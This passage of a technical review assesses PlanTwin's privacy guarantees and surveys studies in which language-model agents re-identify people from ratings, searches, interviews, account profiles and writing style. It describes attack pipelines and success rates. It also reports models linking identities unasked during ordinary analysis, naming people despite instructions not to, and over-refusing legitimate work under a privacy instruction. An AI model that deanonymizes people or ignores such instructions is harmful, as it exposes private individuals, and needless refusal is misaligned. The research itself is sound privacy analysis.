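
In the other experiment, a small language model did the extraction instead of the fixed rules. It sometimes gave different files nearly identical labels, and plan quality fell by 11 to 15 points for three of the four planners. The same mistakes should also have made the files harder to tell apart. A matching test would have shown how much anonymity increased in exchange for the lower plan quality.

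### Other systems that send descriptions

Several other systems from 2026 also replace private data with descriptions or disguised copies. PlanTwin seems to be the only one whose designers tried to match the result back to its source.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a service that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email, and keeps a permanent log of its decisions. The decision about an email may depend on whether the recipient is outside the company, so the service receives the domain of the address, but not the part before the @ sign or the subject line. Of the 19 fields across five types of action, the service receives 11 unchanged and six in a reduced form like the domain. The other two never leave the agent's side.

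Oswal considers what someone could still learn from each reduced form. A small firm's domain may be enough to identify the firm. If an agent contacts a specialist medical service, the service's name suggests the kind of case, even without patient details. This analysis is more specific than most, but Oswal did not test it by running a re-identification attack.

One of the reductions was supposed to strip record numbers from file paths, but it left "patient-record-778812" intact because it recognised only numbers that stood alone or had a standard format. An automated check found the mistake by searching the entire output for the number. Oswal fixed it by deleting the last part of every path, reasoning that removing a whole component is safer than trying to clean it. PlanTwin's fixed form follows the same principle.

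The log may also be vulnerable to guessing. It stores a hash of the unreduced details of each action, which is a short code that anyone can recompute from the same details. An auditor can use the hash to confirm exactly what the agent did, but anyone else who can read the log could test guesses against it. They might correctly guess a short payment instruction with few possible recipients and amounts, though not the exact wording of a long email.

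*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) applies a similar idea to data analysis. A remote model receives a description of a table and writes a program, which runs locally on the real data. In the paper's main example, the table has 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife. The description gives the name and type of each column and the range of any numbers. For text columns, it lists all the values if there are 50 or fewer, and otherwise gives three examples.

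Pawlak and colleagues measure exposure by the size of a description relative to its table. The wildlife table is 302 times larger than its description, and three smaller tables are between 21 and 134 times larger than theirs. This is a weak measure of privacy, because a birth date, a sex and a ZIP code take up about twenty bytes and were enough to find Weld. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions also contain real values. In the description of a salary table, for example, the top of the range would be somebody's salary.

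They also used the method to extract data from bank statements. A model can't learn a document's layout without seeing an example, so the description was the full text of one sample statement. The customer therefore chose statements that were not critical. Later statements with the same layout never went to the model.

In *SIMTRACE*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) turn the activity logs of online shops into artificial browsing sessions that researchers can share. They replace the identifiers of users and products with codes, and reduce each product to a category and a price range. A language-model agent then acts out the sessions in a simulated copy of the shop, checking each step against the real session it is following. They test how realistic the resulting sessions are and how useful they are for training other models. Close resemblance to real sessions counts as a success in these tests,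 but it might also help an advertising company recognise shoppers it had tracked.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the 75 tests for AI agents in *ARE-bench* from the working folders of real researchers, and left most of the content in place. The folders have an average of 41 files each, including old drafts and failed attempts. In a separate package that the agents never see, they keep the original wording of requests, the mapping of file paths and a record of what they anonymised. Before releasing a task, they check that the folder matches its original state and contains nothing from after the chosen moment, and that the necessary software installs properly.

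None of these three checks would show whether someone could recognise the researcher. A draft in one of these folders may later be published under its authors' names. Anyone who had read the paper, or a model trained on it, might then be able to identify the researcher.

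## The anonymity bound when the attacker's knowledge has no limit

In the matching test, PlanTwin released a file's labels without limit. Yu and colleagues also tried to prove, in three theorems and a proposition, how well it protects files when the disclosure budget is switched on. The first theorem matters most here because it includes a term for what the attacker already knows.

### Bayes' rule and fifteen files

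Suppose a project has 15 code files with identical labels, and a developer asks the remote planner to arrange a security audit of one of them. An attacker at the planner's end starts with a one in 15 chance of guessing which file it is.

The attacker then finds a public notice in which the company apologises for a bug in its refund feature. One of the 15 files handles refunds. Companies often audit code after a bug, so suppose the chance of such a notice is 50% if the refund file is the one under audit and 5% if it is any of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is the refund file is now

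0.50 / (0.50 + 14 × 0.05) = 41.7%

The notice is ten times as likely if the target is the refund file as if it is another file. The side-information ratio, η, is the largest such ratio that anything the attacker knows could produce within an equivalence class. If η is 1, outside knowledge doesn't help the attacker.

The theorem generalises this calculation. Suppose k files look alike and are equally likely to be the target beforehand. Let L be the probability of the attacker's information if the target is the file that fits it best. For each of the other k − 1 files, that probability is at least L/η, because no ratio exceeds η. The chance that the best-fitting file is the target is therefore at most

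L / (L + (k − 1) × L/η) = η / (η + k − 1)

No attacker can do better than picking the best-fitting file, so this bound applies to every attacker. When η = 1, the bound is 1/k, the usual figure for k-anonymity.

| Side-information ratio η | Highest chance of a correct guess among 15 look-alikes | Look-alikes needed to keep the chance to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 10 |
| 10 | 41.7% | 91 |
| 100 | 87.7% | 901 |
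| 1,000 | 98.6% | 9,001 |

Few projects have 901 files with the same labels. An attacker also may not need a single striking fact to reach a ratio of 100, because the ratios from independent clues that point to the same file multiply. Two clues as informative as the refund notice give a ratio of 100, and three give 1,000. A model trained on a company's release notes, conference talks and job advertisements might have several clues of this strength.

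The files must also be equally likely at the start, which may not be true in an audit, since developers probably worry more about some files than others. If one file can be up to r times as likely as another beforehand, r × η replaces η in the formula.

### A high bound is not a successful attack

A bound of 98.6% means that the theorem guarantees almost no protection. It doesn't show that anyone can identify the file, because η depends on the most revealing thing the attacker could know, however unlikely the attacker is to know it.

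Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance of finding a document that names the file, and otherwise knows nothing useful. The document could not exist if the target were a different file, so η is infinite and the bound is 100%. But the attacker would guess correctly only 7.6% of the time (1% from finding the document, plus a 1-in-15 chance of guessing correctly in the other 99% of cases).

Yu and colleagues give no value for η and no way to estimate it. They assume that outside knowledge may favour some look-alikes but "cannot arbitrarily single out one member", which is close to assuming the conclusion. If a model has memorised the project, or a very similar public project, η could be in the thousands or have no finite value, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

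### Small classes and outside knowledge

An attacker can identify a file because few others look like it, or because the attacker has outside knowledge that distinguishes it from similar files. If a file is alone in its class, the bound is 100% whatever η is. This is why the attacker in the matching test was right 94.1% of the time. Yu and colleagues list that result as evidence for their first theorem, but the attacker only compared labels, so the result doesn't indicate how large η might be.

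Coarser labels help against small classes but are much less efficient against outside knowledge, because k has to grow almost in proportion to η. The disclosure budget also works only by keeping classes large. The theorem lists the budget as a condition, but the proof never uses it, and a file can be well within the budget and still be the only one in its class.

The theorem also treats files as look-alikes if their labels agree, ignoring edges even though the planner can see them. Two test files with the same labels count as look-alikes even if one depends on the payment module and the other depends on nothing. Links were enough to single out most of the Enron managers, so ignoring edges could make k much too large.

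All of these look-alikes are in the same project. To bound the chance that someone identifies the company, k would have to be the number of companies whose projects could have produced the same graph. Nobody knows that number, and for a detailed graph of 300 files it may well be one. The bound would then be 100%, though an attacker would still need some way to connect the graph to a name.

### The composition theorem and rare files

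The third theorem covers a planner that learns about a file over many turns. If the fields released so far use up B of the disclosure budget, at least a fraction e^−B of the original class should still look the same as the target. This result is supposed to turn the budget into a guarantee.

The proof has a mistake that neither version of the paper mentions. It adds one field at a time, and a field with b possible values splits the class into at most b groups. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target's group contains at least 1/b of the files. That is true of the largest group, but the target may be in a smaller one. Suppose 99 of 100 files are code and the target is the only container for secrets. Since there are two kinds of file, the proof implies that the target's group has at least 50 files, but it contains only the target.

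A weaker result does hold. If every file is equally likely to be the target and the attacker has no outside knowledge, the average chance of a correct guess is at most b divided by the number of files, or 2% in this example. But the chance is about 1% when the target is a code file and 100% when it is the container, which holds the company's access keys.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an extreme example of how average risk can mislead: a program that picks one person at random from a database and publishes that person's entire record. In a database of a million people, each person's risk is only one in a million, but every run exposes someone.

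### Costs that are too low for the proof

The composition theorem also requires the cost of each field to be at least ln b, the natural logarithm of its number of possible values. Most of the published costs are lower than that:

| Field | Possible values | Cost the theorem requires | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 6 | 1.79 | 0.5 |
| Date of last change | 3 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1.10 | 1 |
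| One use tag | 2 (present or absent) | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| One content tag | 2 (present or absent) | 0.69 | 1 |

The kind would need a cost of 0.69 even in a project with only two kinds of file. Content tags are the only field in the table that meets the requirement. However, the gatekeeper charges only for the tags a file has, and the planner can also learn from missing tags. The class of a file has a cost of 2, which is enough for seven classes. The matching test probably had more than seven, since its results imply about 19 different combinations of kind and class in a typical pool of 30.

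That test also shows that the guarantee can fail. Releasing the kind of a file counts as a privacy loss of 0.5, so the theorem implies that more than 18 files in a pool of 30 should still look the same. An attacker who knew only the kind should then be right about 5% of the time, but in the test the figure was 19.7%.

Raising the costs would satisfy the requirement, but the guarantee would still be very weak. The full description of the sample requirements document costs 8, and e^8 is about 2,981. Even if the theorem were correct, a project would need nearly 45,000 files to guarantee that 15 of them still looked like that document. Yu and colleagues fairly call the cost model "a heuristic, not a formal bound" in the IEEE version's list of limitations, but that is hard to reconcile with a theorem that depends on the costs.

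### Recognising a file in another session

PlanTwin gives files new random numbers in each session, so the planner can't follow a file by its number. The second theorem is about an attacker who compares descriptions from two sessions and decides whether they are of the same file. Under this theorem, if the limit on a file's disclosure is τ, the attacker is at most e^τ times as likely to answer "same" when the file is the same as when it is different.

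A limit of 8 would let the planner see the whole description of the sample document, but it would also permit a ratio of about 2,981. If the second session has 300 files, any of which could be the one the attacker saw before, a clue with that ratio would raise the chance of a particular match from one in 300 to 91%.

The theorem has no term for outside knowledge, and it again leaves out the edges. It also assumes that all descriptions are equally common, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be higher when some are rarer than others. For a description that fits one file in 10,000, the ratio can reach 10,000 despite a limit of 8. As with the composition theorem, the guarantee fails for the files that are easiest to recognise.

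They point out that the attacker would learn nothing if the two sessions had no fields in common. This seems unlikely in practice because the gatekeeper always releases at least the kind.

### A mock-up built from the graph

The proposition concerns the possible extension in which the planner would run ordinary programming tools on a mock-up of the project. A program at the remote end would build the mock-up from the graph, using placeholder files. The argument is that the mock-up depends only on the graph, and the tools' output only on the mock-up, so neither can reveal anything about the real project that the graph did not.

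This is correct if the planner has no outside knowledge related to the project. Unlike the first theorem, the proposition allows for no such knowledge, which is why the preprint warned about models that had memorised the codebase.

A weaker form of the argument can still hold if the planner has outside knowledge. The mock-up then reveals nothing beyond what the graph and that knowledge reveal together, but the protection is no better than the first theorem provides for the same η.

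A mock-up might also help a real model in a way these bounds don't cover, because they assume an attacker who draws every possible conclusion from the evidence, and real models do not. A model might fail to recognise a project from a list of labels, then recognise it after seeing a folder of plausible code. The proposition also requires the program that builds the mock-up to use only the graph. A language model writing the placeholder code would violate this requirement, because it would draw on its training data.

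### Differential privacy for one environment

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record on a release, whatever the attacker already knows, so it might seem a better basis for a guarantee. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, express that limit in terms of what an attacker believes. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a probability p that a certain person's record is in the database. After the release, that probability can be at most

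p / (p + (1 − p) × e^−ε)

With ε = 0.1, for example, an estimate of 50% could rise only to about 52%.

If p is 1/k, the formula becomes e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), which is the bound from PlanTwin's first theorem with e^ε in place of η. The company can choose ε, which depends only on how it prepares the release, but it can't control η, which depends on what the attacker knows, and has no good way to measure it. Kasiviswanathan and Smith proved that, when ε is small, an attacker will reach nearly the same conclusions whether or not the release uses a particular person's data, whatever else the attacker knows.

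To apply the definition, a designer has to decide what counts as one record, which Kazan and colleagues call the privacy unit. For the graph of a private environment, the unit could be a single file or the entire environment.

Suppose the guarantee protects a single file. The local program could report each file's true kind 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other five kinds at random. Any report would then be at most 45 times as likely for one kind of file as for another (90% against 2%), which gives an ε of about 3.8. The planner might manage with one wrong label in ten. But 300 mostly correct labels would still give a clear picture of the project, and the guarantee does not protect that picture because leaving out any one file would hardly change it.

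To hide whose environment it is, the company has to treat the whole environment as the privacy unit. The local program must then be almost as likely to produce any given graph from a hospital's billing system as from an online shop. Under the scheme above, if all 300 files differ in kind between two projects, their ε values add up to about 1,140, which gives no protection. If the company instead allowed a total ε of 1 and divided it equally among the files, the reported kinds would be correct 16.71% of the time, compared with 16.67% for labels chosen at random.

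A cleverer scheme could waste less information, but the definition would still limit the planner as much as the attacker. Suppose there are 50 equally likely types of project. With ε = 1, a planner that relied on the graph could be at most 5.3% sure of the project's type. For the planner to be 90% sure, e^ε would have to be at least 441. At that level, an attacker with no idea which of 10,000 companies owned the project could become at most 4.2% sure of the right one, but an attacker who was already 10% sure could become 98% sure.

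A company could settle for making its project look like any other online shop's. It could then tell the planner that the project is for an online shop, but it would have to withhold the details that distinguish this shop from others, and some tasks depend on those details.

PlanTwin's default rules contain no randomness, so a file that they label as code could never be labeled as a log. The rules therefore do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Yu and colleagues consider differential privacy better suited to training models and publishing aggregate statistics than to describing a project for a planner, and they appear to be right for a single environment.

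### The case for assuming a limited attacker

Defenders of PlanTwin could fairly say that it shouldn't have to protect against unlimited knowledge. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can do so, and the attacker in their proof was contrived. Yu and colleagues say in the preprint that their goal is "not privacy against an omniscient adversary" but limited exposure to an attacker with realistic knowledge. Their example is an attacker who knows that the project probably uses Django, a popular framework for building websites. That knowledge would make the label "authentication module" more revealing, but many companies use Django.

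A low η is plausible for most private files, because a model that has never seen a project has little basis for choosing among 15 identical test files. Knowing a lot about the company doesn't help unless it makes one file more likely than the others. Yu and colleagues also design mainly for a planner that does its job properly but tries to infer what it can from the graph. An obscure internal project with many similar files may be fairly safe from such a planner.

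The assumption is much less plausible when a project closely follows public code or its engineers have described it publicly, because an attacker could then know the specific details that the theorem assumes are scarce. The IEEE version excludes such attackers, so its guarantees do not cover these cases.

Researchers could test the assumption by showing a model one of k look-alike files, giving it the list of candidates, and counting how often it picks the right one. If the files were equally likely beforehand and the model is right a fraction s of the time, then η must be at least s(k − 1)/(1 − s). A model that was right 30% of the time among 15 look-alikes would have an η of at least 6. A low score would be less informative, because the model might have more information about other projects, or might not have used all the information it had.

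## Language models given outside data or allowed to search

Several groups have tested how well language models can identify people from film ratings, search histories and interviews. The researchers supplied the outside data in some tests and had the model search the web for it in others. Nobody seems to have shown a model a set of look-alike files and asked it which one is the target.

### The Netflix attack without the algorithm

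Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a scoring rule for the Netflix data. Ko and colleagues instead told agents running GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, two models from 2025, to compare films, scores, dates and overall rating patterns. The agents could write and run their own code. The researchers also ran the classical algorithm on the same 1,000 histories, allowing dates to differ by up to 14 or 21 days. Each method found the right history this often:

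| Ratings the attacker has | Classical, 14 days | Classical, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With only two ratings, GPT-5 was well ahead. Claude 4.5 often did not narrow the candidates down to one, and its score varied by ±19 points across the three samples of users.

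The 21-day version is the fairer comparison because Ko and colleagues had shifted the dates by up to 21 days, and a 14-day limit rejects about a third of the true dates. GPT-5 may also have benefited from guessing more readily. The classical algorithm abstains when no record stands out, while GPT-5 broke ties using weak clues, such as slightly closer dates. In this test, the right history was always in the pool and a wrong answer was penalized no more than an abstention. If the target had been missing from the pool, guessing from weak clues could have produced a false match.

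### Matching people during an ordinary task

Ko and colleagues also built a test called InferLink, in which the agent receives two small tables of ten people each. Only one table has identities, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of them rare enough to identify that person. For example, one table might list a shop's customers and their spending, and the other the activity of anonymous reviewers.

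The researchers varied three things. The shared details could be personal habits (such as how often someone asks for refunds), times and places, or a mixture. The user could ask for an ordinary analysis, such as whether people who write more reviews also spend more, or could openly ask the agent to identify someone. An open request could also specify which customer to look for. The table gives the share of 60 tests in which the agent made the match, with the result under a privacy instruction in brackets:

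| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% (5%) | 13% (0%) | 77% (7%) |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% (7%) | 85% (0%) | 92% (7%) |
| Find a particular customer | 72% (20%) | 85% (2%) | 98% (3%) |

GPT-5 could clearly find most of the matches, since the tables were the same in every row, but it seldom did so unless the user asked. Its 13% therefore reflects its behavior more than its ability. Claude 4.5 usually identified the person even when the user asked only about spending. Of all these tests, the spending request comes closest to the situation of a remote planner, which receives a private graph along with an ordinary request.

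The privacy instruction told the agent not to link records across the two tables. It worked well but made the agents less useful. For ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5's task completion rate fell from 97% to 92%, and GPT-5's fell from 87% to 77%. When the user asked for a particular customer, Claude 4.5's rate fell from 99% to 45% because it also refused legitimate parts of the work, while GPT-5's fell only from 87% to 82%.

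### Filling in the gaps in court judgments

How much a model can recover depends heavily on its outside data. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had masked names, dates, places and other personal details. For each masked detail, a program searched a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a small language model used them to guess the original words. In one version, the model reasoned step by step before answering.

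With a collection of court summaries, legal reports and artificial articles about the cases, the ordinary version filled 14.5% of the gaps exactly right and the reasoning version 15.3%. When the collection included the original judgments, they filled 48.7% and 57.2%. Including the judgments therefore improved the results much more than reasoning did. Reasoning helped mainly when the collection contained the answer, and it took about 25 times as long.

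Even with the unmasked text available, the reasoning version missed more than 40% of the gaps, probably because the model is small (4 billion parameters). A leading model would likely miss fewer.

### Searching for AOL users

Ko and colleagues reran the AOL case. They first discarded search histories in which users had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, then chose 40 of the remaining histories in which users repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent running Google's Gemini, with web access, named ten people whose public records fitted the searches.

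Some users had looked up a business whose licence or web domain was in a public register. Other users' searches combined a specialised job with local institutions and venues, or included the title of an unusual project. The researchers picked these 40 histories because they looked identifiable, so the result of ten out of 40 can't be used to estimate how many AOL users an agent could name. Thelma Arnold had confirmed that her searches were hers, but the researchers checked these ten names only against public evidence and did not ask the people themselves.

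In a smaller test, the researchers gave the agent 30 ChatGPT conversations for which they could check its answers, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. It identified one person, correctly. The conversations came from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 possible users, but the agent had no list of them.

### People who had already given their names

The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users in the Hacker News test. Lermen and colleagues had removed only details that would lead straight to a user, such as a personal website. The profiles still included users' institutions, interests and colleagues' names.

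The researchers also ran two smaller tests on Reddit. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics whose usernames had contained their real names, with 72% precision. It identified nine of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page to get CV advice, with 90% precision. The second group had mostly written about software engineering in general terms, which probably explains the lower recall.

Like the Hacker News users, both groups had revealed who they were, so they were probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous.

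### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. An AI interviewer had asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 scientists who seemed to be describing published work and used an agent to search for the publications. Li then compared the likely matches with the interviews by hand and accepted six. Some were theses, which have one author; a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search to the team.

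When Li told Anthropic, it replied that participants had agreed to let the raw transcripts be published and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists, though nobody knows whether they were the same six. Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify the people in 33 interviews and named 11. The researchers rejected two because the interviews contradicted their academic profiles, leaving nine and a precision of 82%. These nine are 27% of the interviews attempted and 7% of all the scientists.

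Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of participants, so these matches are judgments about how well the evidence fits. A match on methods, dates and team may be convincing but could also point to a colleague on the same project.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, covered all 1,250 interviews. In the first round, the model reported high confidence in an answer for 124 of them, but in 60 of these cases it had found Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. The researchers repeated the search for the promising cases and accepted a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 people, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repeating the search removes random mistakes, but a model could make the same mistake every time.

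### Interviews with known answers

To get around this problem, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews about real people. They chose people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit under their own names and collected details from the web pages those people had linked to. For each person, a language model then wrote an interview about using AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers.

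The best five of the 15 combinations of models and settings tested could all search the web, and each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Some models also named a fair number of people without searching, which the next section covers.

The models' main difficulty was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, they answered correctly 91% of the time, but even the model that searched best found the name for only 53% of the interviews. Professors, whose work is easy to look up, were easier to identify than actors. On average, the models correctly named 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors with high confidence.

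Filtering names by the models' stated confidence also improved precision. For the six strongest combinations with search, precision was 18% to 45% over all suggested names, but 89% to 97% over those the models marked as high or very high confidence.

Later models did much better than earlier ones. On a sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% with search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The sample included only interviews that at least one model had already identified, so both figures are higher than they would be for the full set.

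The test favours the attacker because the details came from web pages that the agent could find again. This may explain part of the gap between 48% in this test and 3.4% for the real interviews, although the researchers also used a weaker model and a stricter rule for the interviews.

### Matching accounts in four stages

Sending an agent to search for one person at a time makes it hard to see which part of the attack does the work. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack that matches people between two fixed collections. In the main test they had the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The attack has four stages:

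1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists. It then retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model picks the best of the 100, or none. A stronger model then compares the chosen account with the profile.
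4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only matches above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the accepted matches more reliable but leaves fewer of them.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| First two stages, without the model's choice | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

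Most of the gain at 99% precision came from letting a model read and compare the candidates. The 45.1% is about 445 people, with only about four wrong names among them at that precision, so one or two confident mistakes could change the result substantially. In a separate analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report only 33% for the same pool and precision.

The classical method was also at a disadvantage because it adapted the Netflix attack to 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. A test with film discussions on Reddit was closer to the original Netflix attack. The researchers split the activity of 9,781 users into two parts, one from a general film forum and the other from five specialised ones, then tried to match each user's two parts. At 99% precision, the language-model attack matched 2.8% of users and the classical method matched none.

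The attack worked much better when users had mentioned more of the same films in both halves. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Splitting accounts in half avoids relying on people who revealed their names, but it introduces a different bias, because two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a person's official account and the secret one they keep separate.

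### When most targets have no match

In a larger pool, an attacker must abstain more often to keep the same precision. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues found 68.3% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2% in the full pool of 89,000. Recall fell by about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in pool size. If that continued, recall would be about 45% in a pool of a million.

Precision also depends on how many targets have a match to find, which statisticians call the base rate. Let π be that share. Let R be the share of findable people whom the attacker names correctly, W the share of findable people named wrongly, and F the share of unfindable people for whom the attacker names someone anyway. Then

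precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

On Hacker News, everyone was findable, R was 67% and W was 7.4%. Suppose someone ran the same agent on 10,000 anonymous accounts, and that F was also 7.4%. The results would be:

| Accounts with a findable owner | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,686 | 740 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 669 | 740 | 47% |
| 100 | 67 | 740 | 8% |

Lermen and colleagues argue that an attacker should make no more false identifications among ordinary users than among their test subjects, so its guesses should be reliable in any setting. They may be right about the false identifications, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because in this example precision falls sharply even though the number of wrong names stays the same.

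An attacker can respond by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues tried this on Reddit accounts split by date. They estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still correctly identify 9% of the targets with a match, at 90% precision. To reach that precision, the attack could produce a false match for only about one in a million targets without a match. The test included just 5,000 such targets, far too few to measure so low a rate. Even with no false matches among the 5,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, which would lower precision to about 1.5%.

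A test on real data shows that these attacks can yield little. The EU requires Google to share search data with rival search engines, after removing account details, exact times and rarely searched names. The data groups at most three related searches together, so it lacks the long search histories that made AOL's release so revealing. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) compiled public profiles of 98,501 people, many of whom had spoken at conferences, then used language models to look for those people's searches.

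Google checked the suspected matches and found that many were wrong or impossible to verify. The team had identified about 93 people, or 0.094% of its targets. Google's parent company paid for the study, but the company had argued that an earlier version of the data was unsafe, so it did not clearly benefit from a low rate.

### Refusals

A model may fail to name someone because it can't identify them or because it refuses to. Lermen and colleagues count refusals and abstentions together for the 22 scientists their agent did not name, so it may have been able to identify more than the nine it did.

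Ko and colleagues found that the models in InferLink never refused an ordinary analysis and seldom refused when openly asked to identify someone. The highest refusal rate was 25%, for GPT-5 when the user specified a customer and the data consisted of times and places. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 refused because the request looked too much like tracking a person. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), three models attacked 53 interview transcripts without refusing.

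A model may have recognised someone even if it doesn't name them. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anybody, the models still named a person in 727 of 1,716 attempts. In 37% of the other attempts, the right name had appeared in the search results. A company that runs a remote planner could read those results even if the planner's answer left the name out.

### Cheaper, but not necessarily more skilful

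Lermen and colleagues say language models threaten anonymity mainly by reducing the cost of an attack. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues but would need hours for each person. Their agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, which works out at $1.50 to $6 for each Hacker News user it identified correctly. Li spent less than 50 cents and about four minutes per interview.

Earlier attacks by people were much slower. d'Entremont and colleagues describe an attack on a British labour survey in which researchers searched the web for about three hours per person and correctly matched six out of 50 people using open information. The surveys and interviews are too different to compare directly, but the difference in time is very large.

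The cost per correct name also depends on how many accounts have findable owners. If only 100 of the 10,000 accounts in the example did, each correct name would cost between $150 and $600, and the attacker would still have to separate 67 right names from 740 wrong ones. In the Google test, each confirmed match took three hours of work on average and cost about €105, not counting Google's checking or the use of its models.

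The claim about skill is harder to judge because none of these researchers gave human investigators the same profiles. The distinction may not matter much for large collections, since even a person who could compare two accounts as well as a model does would not read 89,000 of them.

### From rich text to a coarse graph

These attacks used far more information than an abstracted environment description provides. A Hacker News profile can include a city, a university, several jobs and a hobby, whereas a node in PlanTwin's graph might be a medium-sized code file that changed recently. The film test suggests that success falls quickly when few details are shared, and even a single film title is more specific than most of PlanTwin's labels.

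A coarse graph also gives an agent little to search for. Many projects have an authentication module and a payment module, so a search for those labels would return far too many projects. In Wen and Li's test, finding the right page was difficult even with a whole interview. A graph with an unusual combination of tags could be an exception, particularly if the tags pointed to a specialised industry.

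The lack of text would matter less to an attacker who already had named data to compare with the graph. The models matched the Netflix histories and the InferLink tables well, though neither contained prose. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) tested sixteen models on the phone, bank and number-plate records of a simulated city of about 125,000 people. Most of the models named people without enough evidence, but a few leading ones solved most of the tasks and declined to answer when the records were insufficient. Those records contained exact identifiers such as account numbers, which PlanTwin removes.

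When a project follows open-source software, an agent with web access might be able to find the public code and build its own list of candidates, but none of these researchers tried this.

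## Language models using only what they learned in training

A remote planner that receives a private graph may have no web access and no list of candidates, but it still has what it learned in training, which for a leading model covers much of the public record. The best evidence of what a model can do with that knowledge alone comes from a test on prose that Desai and colleagues published in December 2026.

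### One text and no other help

The researchers gave models a single text, asked who wrote it, and told them to name somebody even if they were unsure. Most of the texts were unpublished peer reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had helped run the conference, and he did this part of the work alone so that his colleagues would not see the reviews.

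The table shows how often each model named the right person. All five models came out between September and November 2026.

| Kind of text | Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
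| New papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| New stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| New journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The ICML reviews had 3,342 authors, so a random guess from a complete list would be right about 0.03% of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2 scored 55% without a list and 76% when the researchers added the conference's public list of reviewers to the prompt. Some reviewers were missing from that list, so the highest possible score with it was 84%.

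A detector labelled about half of the journal reviews as AI-written, and the models could hardly ever name who had submitted those. On the rest, Fable 5.2 named the right person 39% of the time. For papers, naming any co-author counted as a success.

On Reddit, success depended heavily on how much the user had posted. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 69% of comments from accounts with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year, and 13% of comments from accounts with 1 to 50. Every comment tested had at least 200 words, so typical Reddit comments would probably be harder to attribute.

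Each model also stated how confident it was. On the new texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who accepted only the answers at or above that confidence would correctly name the writers of about 22% of the texts, compared with 27% for an attacker who accepted every answer, but would avoid most of the wrong names.

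The models rarely refused when the researchers used them through the programming interface (API) for developers. But in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. A model that doesn't name anyone in one product may therefore still be able to name people in another.

### Had the models seen the texts before?

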